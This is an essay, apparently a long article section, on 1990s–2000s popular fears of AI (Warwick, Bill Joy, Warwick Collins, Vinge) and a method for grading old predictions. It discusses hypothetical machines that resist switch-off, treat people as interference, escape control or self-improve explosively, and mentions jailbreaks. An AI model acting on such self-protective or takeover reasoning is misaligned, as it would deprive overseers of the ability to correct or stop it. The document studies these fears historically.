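# Popular fears about AI before 2010: which held up, which did not, and whose judgement that supports

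## The fears and the people who voiced them

Popular fears about artificial intelligence (AI) are warnings, addressed to the general public rather than to specialists, that thinking machines will harm people or slip out of their control. In the 1990s and 2000s, these warnings appeared in newspapers, magazines, films and popular books. They described machines that would improve themselves, come to despise humans, resist being switched off, and shut people out of systems they depended on. Many AI scientists replied that there was little to worry about. AI systems have since become capable enough to provide a test of both the warnings and the reassurances. The results bear on how far to trust each side's intuitions about what comes next.

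### AI between 1990 and 2009

Little of the AI of the period looked threatening. Much of it came out of the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem, such as answering a medical question or maintaining a complicated machine. The US Department of Defense spent heavily on the field, hoping for "smart" weapons, and investors backed a number of Silicon Valley firms. Nearly all of those firms were gone by March 1999, when Gary Chapman of the University of Texas looked back on the boom in a column for the Los Angeles Times, *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, were still small. Banks used some to read handwriting on cheques.

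The subject keywords that the New York Times attached to its articles suggest what "AI" meant to newspaper readers. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) identifies the keywords most closely tied to AI in each five-year span. For 1990 to 1994 they include handwriting, translation and volcanoes, the last because a robot had climbed into one. Chess and Mars appear in the late 1990s, vacuum cleaners and drones after 2000, and search engines and voice recognition after 2005.

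The one great public event was a chess match in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. The Computer History Museum's *Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue project manager C.J. Tan* (1997) records Deep Blue as the first computer system to defeat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. Some experts had not expected this, including Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale. He admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that a year earlier he had told his introductory class such a result was many years off. He still held that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but he thought the usual argument for that view was a bad one.

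### Four groups

Four groups of people formed views about where all this was heading, and their judgement is what the later record can compare.

Journalists and the lay public were the largest group. They had no technical theory of AI risk and mostly got their ideas about it from books, interviews and films.

Writers and film-makers supplied the images. Chapman still opened his column with HAL, the thinking computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), three decades after the film came out. *The Terminator* (1984) added the killer robot, and *The Matrix* (1999) a world in which computers farm humans as living batteries. Few of these people were trying to forecast anything, but their plots follow a pattern that Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal have tried to describe. *Scary Robots*, a later survey of public attitudes, summarises their view that English-language stories about AI revolve around four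 hopes (immortality, ease, gratification and dominance), each with a matching fear. The hope of dominance through machines, for example, is paired with the fear that the machines will rise up.

The early risk writers were a handful of people with a small readership who argued in detail before 2010 that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The main ones were Vernor Vinge, a novelist and professor who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", a point past which change exceeds human understanding; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence; and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist.

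Mainstream researchers, the established AI scientists of universities and industry, had the most direct knowledge of the machines. McDermott belongs here.

Popular and expert fears overlapped. Kevin Warwick, the most vocal British predictor of a machine takeover, was professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. Bill Joy, who wrote the most famous American warning, was one of the leading software engineers of his generation, though he did not work on AI. Hans Moravec, who expected robots to succeed humanity, was a professor of robotics at Carnegie Mellon University. A warning is popular because of its audience, whatever its author's profession, so Warwick's and Joy's count as popular fears, though it would be a mistake to credit them to the intuition of ordinary people.

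### Kevin Warwick, March 1997

Warwick (1997) summarised his book *March of the Machines* in *Come in humans, your time is up*, published in the Times Higher Education Supplement on 7 March 1997, the day after the book came out. He argued that humans dominate the earth because they are the most intelligent things on it, not because of their strength or speed. A single superhuman with a thousand times normal brainpower would pose no lasting threat, he wrote, since people could quietly drown it in the Thames. He considered machines a greater threat because they could become far more intelligent than humans without being conscious or thinking as humans do, and their intelligence could spread across a network.

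Warwick thought a network that could not act on the physical world could at most take over banking, the stock exchange and trade, and he treated this as the mild case. He then imagined an armed network, a defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless aircraft without human involvement. If the system is intelligent, it may decide to fire before the enemy does, especially if the enemy has a similar system, turning war into a chess game between machines.

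Warwick then answered the objection that people can always switch a machine off. He said that switching off a military machine would leave one's own side defenceless. His civilian example was the internet, which he said was too big to turn off and which people depended on too much. He predicted that as it acquired more intelligence, people would "ultimately lose control altogether", and that once machines matched human intelligence, humanity should expect slavery, with "human farms and maybe even human pets".

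Warwick supports some steps better than others. He attributes the loss of control to dependence, a mechanism that readers can examine and that requires no malice from the machine. He supports the claims about farms and pets only with an analogy to how humans treat other animals, and he doesn't explain in the article why a superintelligent network would farm people.

Warwick's dates also changed. The publisher's description of *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997) said robots might be as intelligent as humans in ten years, invoked the "Terminator", and reported his call for an anti-proliferation treaty. Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) gave the figure as 20 to 30 years. In his next book the date was 2050, when machines would keep many humans as general labourers and give them orders in a very limited vocabulary. Fehlinger (1999) copied out that passage for a mailing list in *Re: MEDIA: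 Professor cyborg*. Yudkowsky, who was on the same list, responded to the Salon profile by approving of Warwick's enthusiasm. He wrote that if everyone faced the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence in that spirit, he would not fear the outcome.

Warwick got a lot of coverage but not much respect. Salon named him the futurist British newspapers were most likely to quote on computers conquering the world. It also collected insults aimed at him, including the Guardian's "a stunt in cybernetics" for the chip he had implanted in his arm. Sian Griffiths, reviewing a later book in Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), found the takeover thesis "supremely silly" when put baldly. She also observed that his habit of exaggeration had hurt his standing with more cautious colleagues. But that same month he was due to give the Royal Institution's Christmas lectures, one of the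 most respectable platforms in British popular science.

### The books of 1999 and the press

Warwick was not alone for long. Within a few months around the start of 1999 three American books appeared on machines and intelligence: *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *Robot* by Moravec, and *When Things Start to Think* by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT. Chapman's Los Angeles Times column shows what a sceptical journalist made of them. After HAL comes the thesis that processing power is growing so fast that machines will far outstrip human intelligence in the coming century. Then comes the consequence, that computers may regard people as an evolutionary dead end, "a kind of pet". Chapman attributes that argument to "at least two" of the three authors, Kurzweil and Moravec, but goes on to discuss all three as though they shared it. (Gershenfeld's book is mostly about putting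 computers into everyday objects.)

Kurzweil and Moravec both looked forward to people moving their minds into machines, which Moravec called "mind children", and neither was raising an alarm. The dread came from the audience and the way their ideas were presented. A symposium at Indiana University on 6 March 1999, subtitled "The End of Humanity?", drew more than 300 people.

Chapman gave most of his remaining space to doubters. The philosopher John Searle held that computers only manipulate symbols, whereas brains work with meaning. Rob Kling, who organised the symposium, argued that there was very little demand for general superintelligence because the companies that build machines want robot arms and narrow programs. He also thought the books overlooked society's dependence on "dumb" systems, with the year 2000 bug as the prime example. Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired computer science at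 the University of Texas, said AI had progressed a lot in ten years, but other kinds of programming had absorbed the results, so the public never saw them.

The fear that people would become pets of machines came up repeatedly. Elon University's database of more than 4,000 predictions from the early 1990s includes a 1995 Wired essay by Greg Blonder, a scientist in the communications industry. Blonder assumed that computers double in power every 30 months, or increase about a trillionfold per century, and concluded that they would match people in 2088. He wrote that by 2100 *Homo sapiens* "might make a good pet". The forecaster Paul Saffo was still worrying about this in 2006. These writers seem to have been repeating a familiar image, so their predictions should not be counted as independent forecasts.

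### Bill Joy, April 2000

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired, Joy (2000) describes coming to the subject through those same books. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He writes that a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 first made him take intelligent robots seriously. Kurzweil's book then led him to a passage about gradually increasing dependence on machines, which he learned was by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, and after that he turned to Moravec.

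He argues that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) share the danger of self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, one robot or engineered organism can become many. These technologies also need no rare materials or large facilities, so knowledge alone might let a small group cause destruction that once required a state. He calls this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

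Joy's argument about AI rests on hardware. He had expected computer chips to stop improving steadily around 2010. Then a physicist friend told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, and he extended the trend by 30 years. He reckoned that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to realise what Kurzweil and Moravec described. Once an intelligent robot existed, it was "only a small step to a robot species" that makes evolved copies of itself. For what happens next he relied on Moravec, whose scenario involves no hatred and is very different from Warwick's farms. In a free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live, although taxes and laws might delay this for a long time.

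Joy admitted that in 25 years of designing software and processors he had never felt he was building anything intelligent. He wrote of his early career, "I saw no robots here, or anywhere near." His worry came from extrapolating the growth of computing power and from his experience as an engineer, which had taught him that people overestimate their ability to design reliable systems.

He considered escape into space and protective shields, and rejected both. He proposed relinquishment instead, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His preferred precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with commercial uses. He wanted scientists to adopt something like a Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle where necessary.

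The press took Joy far more seriously than it had taken Warwick. Markoff (2000) reported on the essay as it went on sale, introducing Joy as "an unlikely prophet" who was breaking ranks with a self-congratulatory industry. Joy had also been on CNN by July, when Karin (2000), the director of a supercomputing partnership, published a reply.

Technical readers were less impressed. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos disputed the hardware argument, objecting that faster chips need not be smarter ones. In the same excerpts, published by the Foresight Institute as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he added that people cannot agree even in hindsight on whether cars were a good thing, so they can hardly decide in advance which technologies to forgo. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear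 generator in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they complained that technological prophets have tunnel vision and overlook how society shapes a technology's course.

Pethokoukis points out in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that the self-copying nanomachines Joy feared are still science fiction. That counts against Joy as a forecaster in general, but it doesn't settle whether he was right about robots.

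### How common the fear was

A few famous articles can make a fear look more widespread than it was. The best check is the study by Fast and Horvitz, who collected every article the New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million in total. They kept every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and ticked boxes for particular hopes and concerns, including "loss of control".

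Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one across the 30 years. Loss of control came up 231 times.

Even that number is probably too high. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if at least one of three workers marked it. They tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, by rereading the paragraphs that at least one worker had flagged, and judged that 81% really expressed it. Requiring two workers to agree removed every false positive but also 41% of the genuine cases. They chose the looser rule because many concerns were so rare. If it was about as accurate for loss of control, which they did not check, roughly 190 of the 231 mentions are real. The check also could not find paragraphs that all three workers had missed.

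The 231 mentions also do not all date from before 2010. Coverage of AI grew sharply from late 2009, and the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times as high in the study's last years as in the 1980s, so many of the mentions must come from those later years. One 2009 article reported on a debate among computer scientists about limits on their own research, which Horvitz himself had helped to lead.

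The New York Times is one sober American newspaper, and coverage in the British papers that kept phoning Warwick might have been different. Still, most coverage was cheerful and only some journalists occasionally relayed the prediction of a machine takeover, so it would be wrong to attribute that prediction to "the media" as a whole.

Few opinion polls from before 2010 show what the public thought about AI. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* cites two surveys about automation and jobs, but neither covers the fear of machines escaping control. In a 1965 Harris survey, 8% of Americans felt threatened by automation at work. In a 2008 survey, 16% of full-time workers who used a computer had heard of automation replacing jobs at their own workplace. KDnuggets' *When will robots be smarter than humans?* (2002) is closer to the fear of losing control. Of the 361 visitors to that data-mining website who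 chose to vote, 49% answered "never" and 39% picked a date within a century. However, the voters were not a sample of the public, and the poll asked about timing rather than danger.

The most useful survey is *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006), for which 742 internet specialists and commentators responded to a scenario set in 2020. In it, automated systems would leave people with so little part in surveillance, security and tracking that "technology beyond our control" would create dangers nobody noticed until it was too late to reverse them. Of the respondents, 42% agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% gave no answer. Many accepted one half of the scenario and rejected the other. Respondents had volunteered or been referred by colleagues, so the figures describe only them.

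According to the Pew Research Center, which ran the survey with Elon University, engineers and computer scientists were prominent among those who disagreed, while many sociologists and government workers thought parts of the scenario deserved serious discussion. Fred Baker, who chaired the board of the Internet Society, wrote that no computer would be completely out of control until it could stop people from unplugging it. The programmer Seth Finkelstein called the scenario "the AI bogeyman" and said it was always about 20 years away. Few respondents gave a probability, but Arent Greve, a professor at a Norwegian business school who expected a milder version of the scenario, put the chance of such systems at about 30%.

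### The fears on the list

Stripped of their scenery, the warnings come down to six.

- Machines will improve themselves. Warwick expected robots to reprogram and rebuild themselves without human help, and Joy expected them to make evolved copies.
- Machines that surpass people will despise them, and will enslave them, keep them as pets or give them no thought at all.
- People will be unable to switch the machines off, either because the machines resist or because too much depends on them.
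- Machines will lock people out of the data and systems they need, and people will notice the danger too late to undo it.
- Machines will take over human work, and people with nothing left to sell will be unable to pay for what they need.
- Armed forces will hand weapons to automated systems, which will start or escalate wars on their own.

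## How to turn an old fear into a claim that can be scored

The six fears are too vague to score as they stand. "Machines will despise people" might mean a robot that resents people or a program that ignores human welfare, and it has no date. Scoring it requires finding someone who voiced it, splitting that person's statement into separate claims, and deciding what would have to happen for each claim to be true.

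Others have tried this with predictions about AI, mostly forecasts of when machines would match humans. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five examples, from the 1955 proposal for the conference that gave the field its name to Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives of AI systems. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to discount present forecasts. Their methods can also be applied to warnings, but with the same risks of error, and Armstrong and Sotala made one of these errors themselves.

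### The steps in order

Scoring an old prediction starts with finding its original wording, because predictions change as people repeat them. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser read the rest of the passage and found that Simon expected people to keep their advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. In 1970 Life magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The reporter had also wildly exaggerated what the robot in his article could do, misspelled its name, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Someone who scored Minsky on the popular quotation might blame him for the reporter's mistake.

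The second step is to split the claim into a capability, a behaviour, a motive, an outcome and a date. In Kevin Warwick's 1997 story of an armed network, the capability is a defence system that can launch missiles without human involvement. The behaviour is firing first, and the motive is the expectation that the enemy's system is about to fire. The outcome is a war that no person chose, and the story gives no date. Any of these parts can be wrong while the others are right, so a single grade for the whole story would hide which parts held up.

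Some authors never made an explicit prediction, so the scorer has to extract one. John Searle, one of the doubters in Chapman's column, insisted that his argument about symbols and meaning put no limit on what a computer could do, but Armstrong and colleagues still drew two predictions from it. They read him as saying that AI researchers of the time fooled themselves by giving their symbols names such as "red" and "block". From this they drew the prediction that the symbol-based approach would fail, which they judged correct. The second prediction was that a project using brain-like components has better chances than one that copies the mind's functions, and in 2014 they called it too early to judge. It is no easier to judge in 2026, when the leading systems are neural networks that loosely resemble brains but run on ordinary digital chips, so the claim needs a sharper test before anyone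 can grade it.

Third, before looking at the evidence, the scorer writes down what would count as the claim holding up. Anyone doing this in 2026 already knows some of what happened, but writing the test for a reader of the time partly corrects for that. Armstrong and colleagues told volunteers judging Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 to ask whether each one would have helped somebody planning ahead in 1999, not whether it looked impressive afterwards.

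The fourth step is to grade each part.

- Held up: the thing has happened, in the sense fixed beforehand.
- Held up in part: a weaker or narrower version has happened.
- Did not hold up: the claim was due and the facts go against it.
- Not yet due: the date or condition in the claim has not arrived.

A warning also counts as a false alarm if the event did not happen by the predicted date. False alarms need a separate count, because a person who warns of everything will be right some of the time.

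It helps if someone other than the forecaster does the grading. Armstrong and colleagues broke Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. Of the volunteers' 531 verdicts, 228 (43%) were "true" or "weakly true". In his own reviews, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The volunteers' figure is uncertain too. In 58 of the verdicts, they could not classify the statement, and leaving those out raises the score to 48%. A second group, which worked without randomisation, graded more harshly.

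Ideally the grader would not know who made the prediction. If that is impossible, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the grader imagine it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, or from the Unabomber, and check whether their opinion changes. Bill Joy ran this test by accident with the passage by Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

Last, the scorer records separately whether the stated reason was right, because a forecast that came true by luck is no basis for trusting the same person's next one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to computing, argued in 1965 that AI's early successes would stall because computers could not cope with ambiguity and context. Armstrong and colleagues found that he was often right, and for the right reasons. Muehlhauser had expected to find Dreyfus misinformed but came to the same view after reading the original. Dreyfus also suggested, wrongly, that digital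 computers might be near their limit.

### Strictness, laboratory tests and dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, warn against exaggerating an opponent's claim until it is easy to refute and narrowing one's own until it is easy to defend, a trick they found in Schopenhauer's guide to winning arguments. They look instead for the most reasonable version of a claim that could still turn out false. For old warnings, a workable rule is to be strict about numbers and dates and charitable about vocabulary. For example, a writer who said "information superhighway" in the 1990s meant the internet. The same rule should apply to the scientists who told the public not to worry.

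Reading a claim too charitably leaves it with no content. One of Armstrong and Sotala's examples is a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The proof still allows a machine that outperforms every human in every circumstance a human will ever meet, although it seems at first to rule out AI altogether.

Many warnings also have a weak and a strong version, and the scorer should grade both. Armstrong and colleagues divided Omohundro's thesis this way. They thought it nearly certain that AI systems could develop drives such as self-protection without anyone programming them in. They thought the strong version, that AI systems very probably would develop such drives, needed further assumptions, since many intelligent humans do not seek power or self-improvement.

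How much a laboratory test counts depends on whether the claim is about what machines could do, tend to do, or will do. One sound experiment is enough to support the claim that a machine could deceive its operators. Experiments alone cannot confirm a prediction that machines will enslave people. For claims about what machines tend to do, the score depends on how often the behaviour appeared, how hard the experimenters pushed for it, and whether it also appeared in ordinary use. A tendency that has appeared only in tests built to provoke it should get "held up in part" at most.

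A claim should not be scored as right or wrong before it is due. Greg Blonder's prediction in Elon University's collection, that computers will drive humans to extinction in 2088, can't be scored for another six decades. Kevin Warwick's prediction of human farms depends on machines matching human intelligence, so it can't be scored until they do. But announcing a new date doesn't extend the original deadline. The ten-year figure attached to Warwick's 1997 book ran out in 2007, and his later date of 2050 is a separate prediction. A little leeway is fair, as when Armstrong and colleagues counted Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as correct if they had come true by 2011.

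A missed date should not count against the rest of a claim, because dates are the part people forecast worst. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish progress that needs only hard work, which managers can schedule fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical problem that was still unsolved, despite heavy work, when their paper came out in 2014. They saw no good way to predict when a solution would come.

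### A worked example: "Lock up your laptops"

In December 1997, nine months after Kevin Warwick's article, the British magazine Prospect published "Lock up your laptops", an essay by Warwick Collins, a novelist who had studied biology. Collins had already used the idea in his novel *Computer One* (1993). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Collins, Warwick* describes the novel's setting as a computer-run world whose people have too much leisure, where the network comes to see humanity as a threat.

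The essay has more of an argument than most popular warnings. Collins expected computers to run the factories that make computers, and the network to gain control of its own energy supply. He argued that a new species would then exist, evolving much faster than humans and living wherever humans live. When two species compete for the same niche, one usually ousts the other. He considered consciousness irrelevant, since mammals did not have to copy dinosaurs to replace them. He also thought the machines could take over without wanting to. A system told to keep itself in repair would scan its surroundings for possible causes of malfunction and find people, who can interfere with it.

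Collins's argument is weakest in its claim that computers and people share a niche. He inferred competition from the fact that computers are everywhere people are, but dogs and wheat are too, and they aren't our competitors. He needed to show that machines and people would depend on the same limited resources.

Six of his claims are definite enough to test.

| What Collins claimed | When it falls due | What would count as held up |
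|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell a neural network not to attack people "in the expectation that this instruction will be absolute" | From 1997 | No developer can give a neural network a prohibition and guarantee that it will hold whatever the input |
| An instruction to self-repair has "an effect analogous to a motivational system of self-defence" | No date | A system with an ordinary task, and no instruction to protect itself, acts to stop people interfering with it |
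| Linked computers are "likely to be a single organism of unprecedented complexity and intelligence" | From 1997, since he wrote of it as already living among us | The internet as a whole acts as one agent, with aims that none of its owners gave it |
| "Within 40 years, computers will control factories which make other computers", in a closed loop | December 2037 | Factories produce computers, and the equipment for more such factories, with no people in the chain |
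| The internet has no off switch, and will have none unless people agree on the danger and build one | From 1997 | No person or body can shut down the whole internet |
| People have "at most two or three decades" of reasonable safety, then increasing risk | Between December 2017 and December 2027 | No serious loss of control before the window opens; before it closes, people who build AI judge the danger real and growing |

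The evidence on self-defence belongs under machines that resist being switched off, and the evidence on off switches belongs under lockout. The other four can be graded here.

The claim about neural networks held up. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and their developers instruct and train them not to help with violence. But users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to do what its developer forbade, and no company can promise that a prohibition will hold for every input. Collins said that a guarantee was impossible, so failures in tests support his claim as much as failures in use. He also deserves some credit for picking out neural networks when they were best known for reading cheques.

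Collins's reason was only half right. He saw that neural networks work by "a series of weighted 'maybes'" rather than by fixed rules, which is close to the real difficulty. Developers shape a model's behaviour through examples and feedback, an instruction is one more influence on the output, and nobody can check every case. But Collins blamed the way neural networks "constantly revise their knowledge systems" as they operate. In most language models, the connection strengths stay fixed while people use them, and instructions still fail.

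The fear that networked computers would merge into a single organism did not hold up. Collins argued that when one computer can read everything in another without delay, the two have merged. Almost no computers on the internet can read each other this way, because their owners use passwords, encryption and firewalls to keep one another out. The AI systems that run on it are separate products of rival companies. Some work in large teams and exchange messages, but people set up those teams and give them their tasks, and a team of agents is still very far from a whole network with one mind.

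The deadline for Collins's prediction about factories has not yet passed. The test has to include the closed loop because computers already controlled much of the machinery in chip plants when he wrote, so on a loose reading his prediction had already come true. He plainly meant a closed loop, and in 2026 the loop is still open because people design, build, supply and repair the plants. His supporting reason already looks weak. He thought growth at the rate of the time would be enough, without special technical breakthroughs, but the AI of 2026 owes a great deal to training methods and network designs that did not exist in 1997.

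The safe period held up in part. No AI system had seriously escaped human control by the end of 2017. In May 2023, well inside the window, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Collins's prediction could easily have failed. AI might have remained as feeble as it was in 1997, or its builders might have continued to see it as an ordinary technology. The grade is not a full "held up" because the statement shows only that the signatories believed there was a danger, and they were not worried about a species growing out of the internet.

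### How scoring goes wrong

Collins is a good example partly because some of his essay reads so well now, but that also makes him poor evidence about popular writers in general. Anyone who searches old magazines for passages that sound like 2026 will find a few. Readers can recognise this error when a list of successes includes no failures and doesn't say where the scorer looked.

Picking famous failures is just as misleading, because the optimists were the ones people quoted. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up collection of public forecasts of human-level AI, all six forecasts made before 1980 expected it in less than 30 years, the typical forecast across the whole collection. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, put the probability of that happening by chance at 1.6%. But its *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that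 a larger early survey shows no such optimism. Muehlhauser gives figures for a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists: 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

The case studies by Armstrong and colleagues have the same problem. A philosopher who saw what the experts missed and eminent scientists who badly underestimated their task make better stories than cautious experts who were roughly right. So these five famous cases are weak evidence that experts are generally overconfident.

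The remedy is to choose a source first and then score everything in it, as Fast and Horvitz did with the New York Times. Even then, the source may be lopsided. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts in the AI Impacts collection and found that 46 came from three places: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky belonged to the futurist circle, and his institute had paid for the original search. People with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

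Some predictions never enter a collection. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The original collection listed Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. For old fears, the equivalent mistake would be to record every warning and overlook the reassurances. A reassurance such as "There is nothing to worry about" is also a prediction, so it needs a test and a grade too.

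Repeated predictions inflate the count. The collection shrank from 95 forecasts to 65 largely because AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that were biased or off the subject. Duplicates are harder to identify among popular fears. In March 1997 Warwick challenged his readers to imagine switching off the internet, and in December Collins invited his readers to try it. Two years earlier, the psychologist Robert Epstein had told Wired that true AIs would copy themselves across the network, that there would be "no way to turn them off", and that together they would form "a world mind". Elon University's database preserves both remarks.

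Three people voiced much the same idea within about two years, possibly without copying each other. Epstein had presumably not come across *Computer One*, since he complained that every novel he had seen about AI had missed the internet. But all three were reacting to the sudden growth of the same network and had the same science fiction to draw on, so their agreement should count for more than one prediction but much less than three independent ones.

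The easiest way to catch vague wording is to ask what would have proved the author wrong. Collins wrote that computer networks increasingly resemble organisms, in that nobody can easily predict the behaviour of the whole from the parts. He cited the Wall Street crash of 1987, which he blamed on programs that kept selling as prices fell. Any surprising failure in any network would seem to support his claim, including the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour amid heavy automated trading. The claim may well be true, but it rules out so little that it should earn hardly any credit.

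Hindsight makes forecasts that came true look obvious and failed ones look foolish, and this bias is hard to notice in oneself. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a sensible reader of the time should have trusted the 1955 conference proposal over Dreyfus, because its organisers had built working machines, had a detailed plan and knew many of the difficulties. Muehlhauser thought that, at the time, he might well have believed the early optimists after less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to them, but would probably have sided with the sceptics after more than 40 hours. He admitted that he could not know how Dreyfus would have read to someone unaware of the next 50 years.

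The last error concerns who counts as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala reported in 2012 that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and the 2014 paper repeated the claim. If it were true, there would be little point in asking whether scientists or the public judged timing better. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at the forecast, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible answers. As a result, Kurzweil and Moravec, among others, appeared as both experts and non-experts, and Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, appeared as a non-expert. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake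 only because the data were public.

When Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by who had made them, the groups did differ. Among researchers who work specifically on human-level AI, 54% of forecasts were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were for more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers the figures were 27% and 23%, and for people who were neither researchers nor futurists, 13% and 50%. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts only 13, 16 and 6 statements from these groups, respectively, since 2000, and warns that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a field. The comparison does not show which group was right.

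## Machines that improve themselves

In the film *Terminator 2* (1991), a robot from the future explains how the war with the machines began. An American defence computer called Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and "begins to learn at a geometric rate". It becomes self-aware 25 days later and attacks.

Two years after the film, Vernor Vinge made a similar prediction in earnest in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay written for a NASA-sponsored symposium and also printed in the magazine Whole Earth Review. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had already been saying "thirty years" for three decades, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

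### Good's argument

Vinge took the core of his case from a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War and later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The passage Vinge quotes contains the whole argument.

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
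2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

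The argument is sound as far as the third step. The fourth needs two premises that are missing from the passage. One is that each improvement increases the machine's design ability by more than it increases the difficulty of the next improvement. The other is that machine design is limited by thinking rather than by building, testing and waiting for results. Good also compared his machine with individuals, but thousands of people design computers together, so a machine could beat any one of them and still be slower than the whole industry.

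Something that grows at a "geometric rate" multiplies by the same factor in every period, as computer chips had been doing for decades before Skynet. For an explosion, the periods themselves must get shorter. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double in ability, and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. The doublings then take 12 months, 8.4, 5.9 and so on, and any number of them will take less than 40 months in total. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last, the machines keep improving but progress slows. Vinge understood that the periods must get shorter, since he wrote of new intelligences arriving "on a still-shorter time scale".

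He also thought the change would be sudden. It might come "in the blink of an eye" and might surprise even the researchers. He wondered what the world would look like a month or two later, "or a day or two".

The fear therefore combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the next.

- **AI will do AI research.** In the weak version, AI does a large part of the work at a leading laboratory. In the strong version, it takes an open research question to a sound answer without people.
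- **This will speed up progress.** The claim holds up if a laboratory's models improve faster than they used to and AI is the main reason.
- **The speed-up will run away within days, in a single machine.** The claim falls due once a machine surpasses people at AI research. It holds up if that machine then goes far beyond them in days or weeks.

### How much of the research AI does

AI models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reports in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that researchers increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too. Clark also cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and measures the longest tasks they can complete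 half the time. For the best model, these grew from tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds in 2022 to tasks that take about 12 hours by the spring of 2026, roughly ten doublings in four years.

Models also help train other models. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship, had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and had saved its researchers weeks.

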